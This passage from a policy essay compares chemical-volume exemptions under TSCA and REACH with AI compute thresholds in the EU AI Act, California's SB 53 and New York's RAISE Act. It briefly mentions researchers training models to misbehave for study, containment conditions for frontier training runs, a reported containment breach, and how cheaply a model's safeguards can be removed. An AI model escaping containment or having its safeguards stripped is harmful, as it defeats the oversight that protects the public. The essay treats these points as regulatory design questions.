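An exclusion matters more at 10^23 FLOP, where the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. At the same price per operation, such a run would cost about $70,000, which a research grant could cover. If duties applied from the start of training and research had no exclusion, a university group might have to write a copyright policy and technical documentation for a model it meant to study for a few months and then delete. Some safety researchers also train small models to misbehave so they can learn how to detect or correct the behaviour. They could not run these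 experiments if they had to remove the behaviour first.

Lawmakers can protect this work by exempting certain institutions. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. TSCA similarly excludes non-commercial research by universities, governments and independent nonprofits. Under EPA's 1986 notice, university research funded by a company is non-commercial if the money is an outright gift, but commercial if the company keeps the patent rights.

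The source of funding doesn't change how toxic a substance is or what a model can do if it escapes. Exempting universities is safe enough while they can't afford the largest training runs, but exempting a publicly funded project that could afford them would be a poor rule.

### An exemption with conditions

EPA's rules for microorganisms, which TSCA also covers, are a better precedent for large AI experiments. In 1986 EPA was considering whether to change its definition of small quantities for microorganisms that researchers release in field tests. Living organisms can multiply after release, so the initial amount does not limit later exposure.

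A later rule, 40 CFR 725.238, exempts field research on certain listed microorganisms from prior EPA review. Under the conditions, as reproduced by the compliance-guide publisher J. J. Keller, a technically qualified individual must conduct or directly supervise the work, and the company must send EPA a signed certification before the work begins.

No AI law in force has an exemption of this kind, but lawmakers could model one on the exemptions for chemical research. Research below a compute threshold would need no filing. Above the threshold, a developer would notify the regulator before training, as a company does for PPORD, and state the expected compute, the purpose of the run, and which staff and outside testers would have access. The developer would not have to complete the evaluations and documents that the law requires for release. In return, it would have to keep the model off the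 live internet, monitor its behavior, and be able to stop it quickly.

OpenAI already does some of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The exemption would end when the developer released the model or let its staff use it for ordinary work. A breach of containment would suspend the exemption until an independent party had checked the repair. This rule would have required OpenAI to stop the affected run in September, report the incident, and wait for an independent check of the repair before resuming.

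Enforcement would be harder than for chemicals. Under PPORD, a company can use shipping and disposal records to account for the substance it has made. A developer has no equivalent way to prove that no copy of a model has left the building, because stealing a copy leaves the original in place. The regulator would need staff who could inspect the developer's security and try to break the containment themselves. The exemption would also need to be much shorter than the five years allowed under REACH, since a developer could train several generations of models in that time.

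## What is counted, and how the lines move

A threshold depends on its unit as well as its number. REACH counts the tonnes of a substance that one company makes or imports in a year, and AI laws count the operations used to train one model. Both leave out quantities that could matter for safety. Regulators also have to decide when to change the number, which has been much easier for chemicals than it will be for AI.

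### Ten companies at nine tonnes each

REACH applies its tonnage bands "per manufacturer or importer" (REACH Online, *Article 138*). Suppose ten European companies each make nine tonnes a year of the gear-oil additive. Each is in the lowest band, so it has to supply only the Annex VII tests and doesn't have to write a chemical safety report. Together they put 90 tonnes on the market, but a single company making that much would also have to study repeated doses, screen for effects on reproduction and assess the additive's safety. If a hundred companies made 900 kilograms each, the total would still be 90 tonnes, but none of them would have to register.

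The ten companies can share one set of tests, but REACH doesn't add their tonnages together. This weakens the argument that a volume limit caps average exposure, because the cap rises with every new producer. Counting by company is more practical, though, because a company knows its own output but usually not its competitors'. Under a combined count, it could also move into a higher tonnage band because a rival had opened a factory.

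EPA considers the combined volume when a second company applies for a low volume exemption for the same substance. Under the rule in eCFR, it can approve the second application only if it determines that exposure and releases at that combined volume will not present an unreasonable risk.

Suppose the gear-oil company makes 6,000 kilograms a year under its exemption and releases 1%, or 60 kilograms, into a river where EPA would be worried about more than 80 kilograms a year. A second company wants to make 6,000 kilograms a year on the same river with a cleaner process that releases 0.5%, or 30 kilograms. The total would be 90 kilograms, so EPA would propose to deny the second company's application.

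If the combined exposure or release is the only reason for denial, EPA must notify the first company. That company then has 21 days to withdraw its exemption or certify that it is using the exemption. To certify, it must have started production or intend to start within a year of the end of its own review period. If it doesn't reply, EPA begins to revoke the exemption. A company therefore can't block a competitor with an exemption it never uses. But if the gear-oil company is already making its chemical, it keeps its exemption, even though the second company's process is cleaner. The second company would have to reduce its releases further or file a premanufacture notice.

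EPA can do this because every exempt producer has to apply. Under REACH, companies below one tonne don't have to register, so the authorities may not know how many there are.

### Which operations count

Compute thresholds apply to each model separately. A developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of the models exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold. This is less of a problem than it is with ten chemical companies, because people can absorb the same substance from all ten and the exposures add up, whereas ten modest models don't usually amount to one very capable model. There may be exceptions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers increasingly divide a task among many models working in parallel, and see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working together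 are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the compute count for a single model includes computation used before deployment to enhance the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces). In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This cumulative total applies to the 10^25 threshold, while for the 10^23 threshold providers count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters.

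| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that updates the parameters | Tests that only measure what the model can do |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
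| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching people better methods |

These rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 to write 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a 40-billion-parameter model on that text, using another 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer made the text public, it could apparently leave out the first figure and report 2.4 × 10^24. The compute used to train the larger model, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, doesn't count in either case.

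Companies have objected to the rule on synthetic data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the compute used to generate such data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix. The Commission kept the requirement. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ten.

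Ball and Ramakrishnan list other difficulties. The Commission's guidelines resolved some of them later the same month, but one remains open. Developers are trying to automate AI research, so a model might discover a training method that makes its successor much more capable. The guidelines exclude exploratory research if it improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". They don't specify whether the exclusion applies if another model learns the lessons.

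California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If training a model took 8 × 10^25 operations and generating private synthetic data for it took another 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method but perhaps only 8 × 10^25 by California's. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such differences could put the same model above a threshold in one jurisdiction and below an identical threshold in another, and could encourage developers to arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

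### When a modified model counts as new

A chemical company that changes a molecule has made a different substance, but AI developers change their models all the time, and it is often unclear whether the result is a new model. For the Commission, this depends on who makes the change. If the original provider keeps developing a model after the main pre-training run, even after release, the Commission treats it as the same model and adds up the compute. A provider that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training has crossed the 10^25 threshold and must notify the Commission.

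If another company modifies the model, the Commission generally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must meet all the duties for such models.

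If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute it took to train the original model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more compute. With a fixed limit, a company could train a small model on far more new data than a large one before counting as the provider of the modified model. But the proportion makes the limit very high for the largest models. A third of the training compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

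The rule also has gaps much like the one between the ten chemical companies. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they add 90% in total without any of them becoming a provider. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so under this criterion neither company has to notify the Commission.

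Compute is a poor guide to what a modification does. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, as Williams and colleagues warned, and would fall far below the one-third threshold. That threshold is only indicative. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *New JRC collection* (2025), a set of reports by outside experts, includes a proposed framework for comparing how a model behaves before and after modification. This alternative would catch more of the modifications that matter, but someone would have to test each modified model.

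### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating companies instead of models. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball joined the White House as an AI adviser after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.)

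The company's duties would cover all its work on AI. It might have to report at regular intervals whether any of its models had developed dangerous new abilities and how it had tested for them. Nobody would have to decide whether the latest version was a new model. The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a powerful training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Since the duties wouldn't depend on a model's release, they could cover the internal use of models that the EU's research exclusions may leave out.

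Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring and one compromised model can affect others that the company builds with it. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run.

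They also reject a trigger based on dangerous abilities, at least for now, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A spending threshold doesn't have this problem, and legislators can follow companies' budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that only a few companies are large enough for this to matter. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. If a developer can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, a company spending $100 million could produce a model that would have worried regulators a year earlier, and the law wouldn't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen and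 admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

A spending threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the first dangerous models but a poor way to find later copies of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed approach, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 comes close to this, although its heavier duties also depend on revenue.

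### How the chemical limits have moved

EPA raised the limit for the low volume exemption tenfold, to 10,000 kilograms, after almost ten years of experience with the old limit. Companies making between 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms of a substance had been submitting full premanufacture notices during that time, so EPA was drawing on its own reviews when it found that few of these substances were significantly riskier than those below the old limit. In the Federal Register, it also cited its reviews of more than 25,000 new substances over 16 years.

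Between June 1992 and January 1993, EPA had to suspend its review of more than 12% of exemption applications while it waited for missing information. When it raised the limit, it therefore asked applicants for more information and lengthened the review from 21 to 30 days. Assuming 2,000 new-chemical submissions a year, it expected the changes to save the government $2.5 million to $3.1 million annually and industry $400,000 to $700,000.

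For its formal risk assessment, EPA relied mainly on the one it had prepared for the 1985 exemption and an earlier version from 1982. But it had at least examined substances above the old limit before reducing the review they required.

Article 138 of REACH required the European Commission to review whether companies should have to assess the safety of substances below 10 tonnes. The deadline was June 2014 for substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and June 2019 for the rest. The Commission also had to review the data requirements for the 1–10 tonne band, taking into account newer methods such as computer predictions of toxicity.

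Article 138 of REACH required the Commission to carry out reviews but let it decide whether to propose changes. The review it published in 2020 estimated the cost of identifying more of the hazardous substances that companies make or import in quantities below 10 tonnes a year. Any changes were to come through the wider revision of REACH, which the Commission set aside in April 2026, so companies in that band still generally don't have to write a chemical safety report.

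### Who can change each threshold

| Threshold | Who can change it | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| US low volume exemption, 10,000 kg | EPA, by issuing a rule after public comment | Raised from 1,000 kg in 1995 |
| REACH tonnage bands | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | None |
| EU systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None |
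| EU general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Raised from 10^22 between the draft and final guidelines in 2025 |
| California and New York, 10^26 operations | Each state's legislature | None |
| South Korea, 10^26 FLOP | The government, by decree | None |

California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

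A regulator can quickly change a threshold that isn't in a statute, as the European Commission did with its 10^23 FLOP figure. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation and final versions, gives the figure in the Commission's consultation paper as 10^22 FLOP. The consultation opened on April 22, 2025, and the final guidelines appeared on July 18 with a figure ten times higher. The Commission explained that several of the models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the act should cover. EPA's own tenfold increase had taken just over two years from proposal to final rule.

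### The dispute over 10^25

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without a new law, so that the threshold can keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural network research, was among the experts who also supported revising the figure.

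The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that it had still not committed to a new figure, although experts and governments had urged it to adopt one. He described the choice as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies legal predictability.

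Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The threshold was still 10^25. A provider that considers the threshold outdated can contest the classification of its own models, but must do so separately for each one.

The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because developers often don't publish their training compute. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30 in May 2026, a figure it attributes to Epoch AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148. The lower threshold for general-purpose models covers many more. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that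 by July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might have been.

### Reasons to go up and reasons to go down

A compute threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones. But if its purpose is to identify models with a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less compute.

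Suppose the first models that can seriously help an attacker appear in 2026 and take 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for the same ability falls tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, a threshold meant to cover models with that ability would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP by 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold meant to stay equally close to the frontier would have to rise from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP over the same two years, making it 2,500 times the other threshold.

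The EU's definition supports raising the compute threshold over time, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time. California defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which supports lowering the threshold. The arrival of a better model doesn't make an older one less able to cause that harm.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes testing every model above a threshold for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold if the tests find none. This is close to what EPA did in 1995. The proposal would keep the duties on a few companies that can afford them and let evaluators concentrate on models whose abilities nobody has yet examined. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue against leaving a threshold fixed, because as more models cross it, the regulator has to spread its few experts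 over models that are no longer at the frontier.

Transformer also mentions the case for lowering thresholds as dangerous abilities reach smaller models, but leaves the question open. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, reinforcement learning and greater efficiency as developments that undermine the EU's threshold. However, lowering a threshold also brings in many models that aren't dangerous. If the EU cut its threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP to catch a few dangerous small models, it would have to supervise hundreds of models, many from companies that could barely afford the tests.

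A threshold could instead move automatically with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly stable. But a developer planning a model might not know whether it would still be above the threshold on release, and last year's dangerous models would no longer be covered once somebody trained a much larger one.

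The burden on companies, which France and Germany cite, is a reason to raise the EU threshold, but it is not evidence that models just above the threshold are safe. To judge their safety, the Commission would need test results from those models, much as EPA had reviews of substances above its old limit. Providers have had to run such tests only since August 2025.

Past reviews stay useful longer for chemicals than past tests do for AI models. Five thousand kilograms of a detergent additive was the same amount in 1995 as in 1985, so EPA could use ten years of reviews to judge what to expect from the next substance made at that volume. The main changes in chemistry are in what people know about a substance and how they use it. When EPA became more worried about PFAS, it excluded them from the exemption without changing the 10,000-kilogram limit. By contrast, a developer using 10^25 FLOP in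 2027 will probably get a more capable model than one that used the same amount in 2025, so the regulator would have to test the new model even if every 10^25 FLOP model from 2025 had passed its tests.
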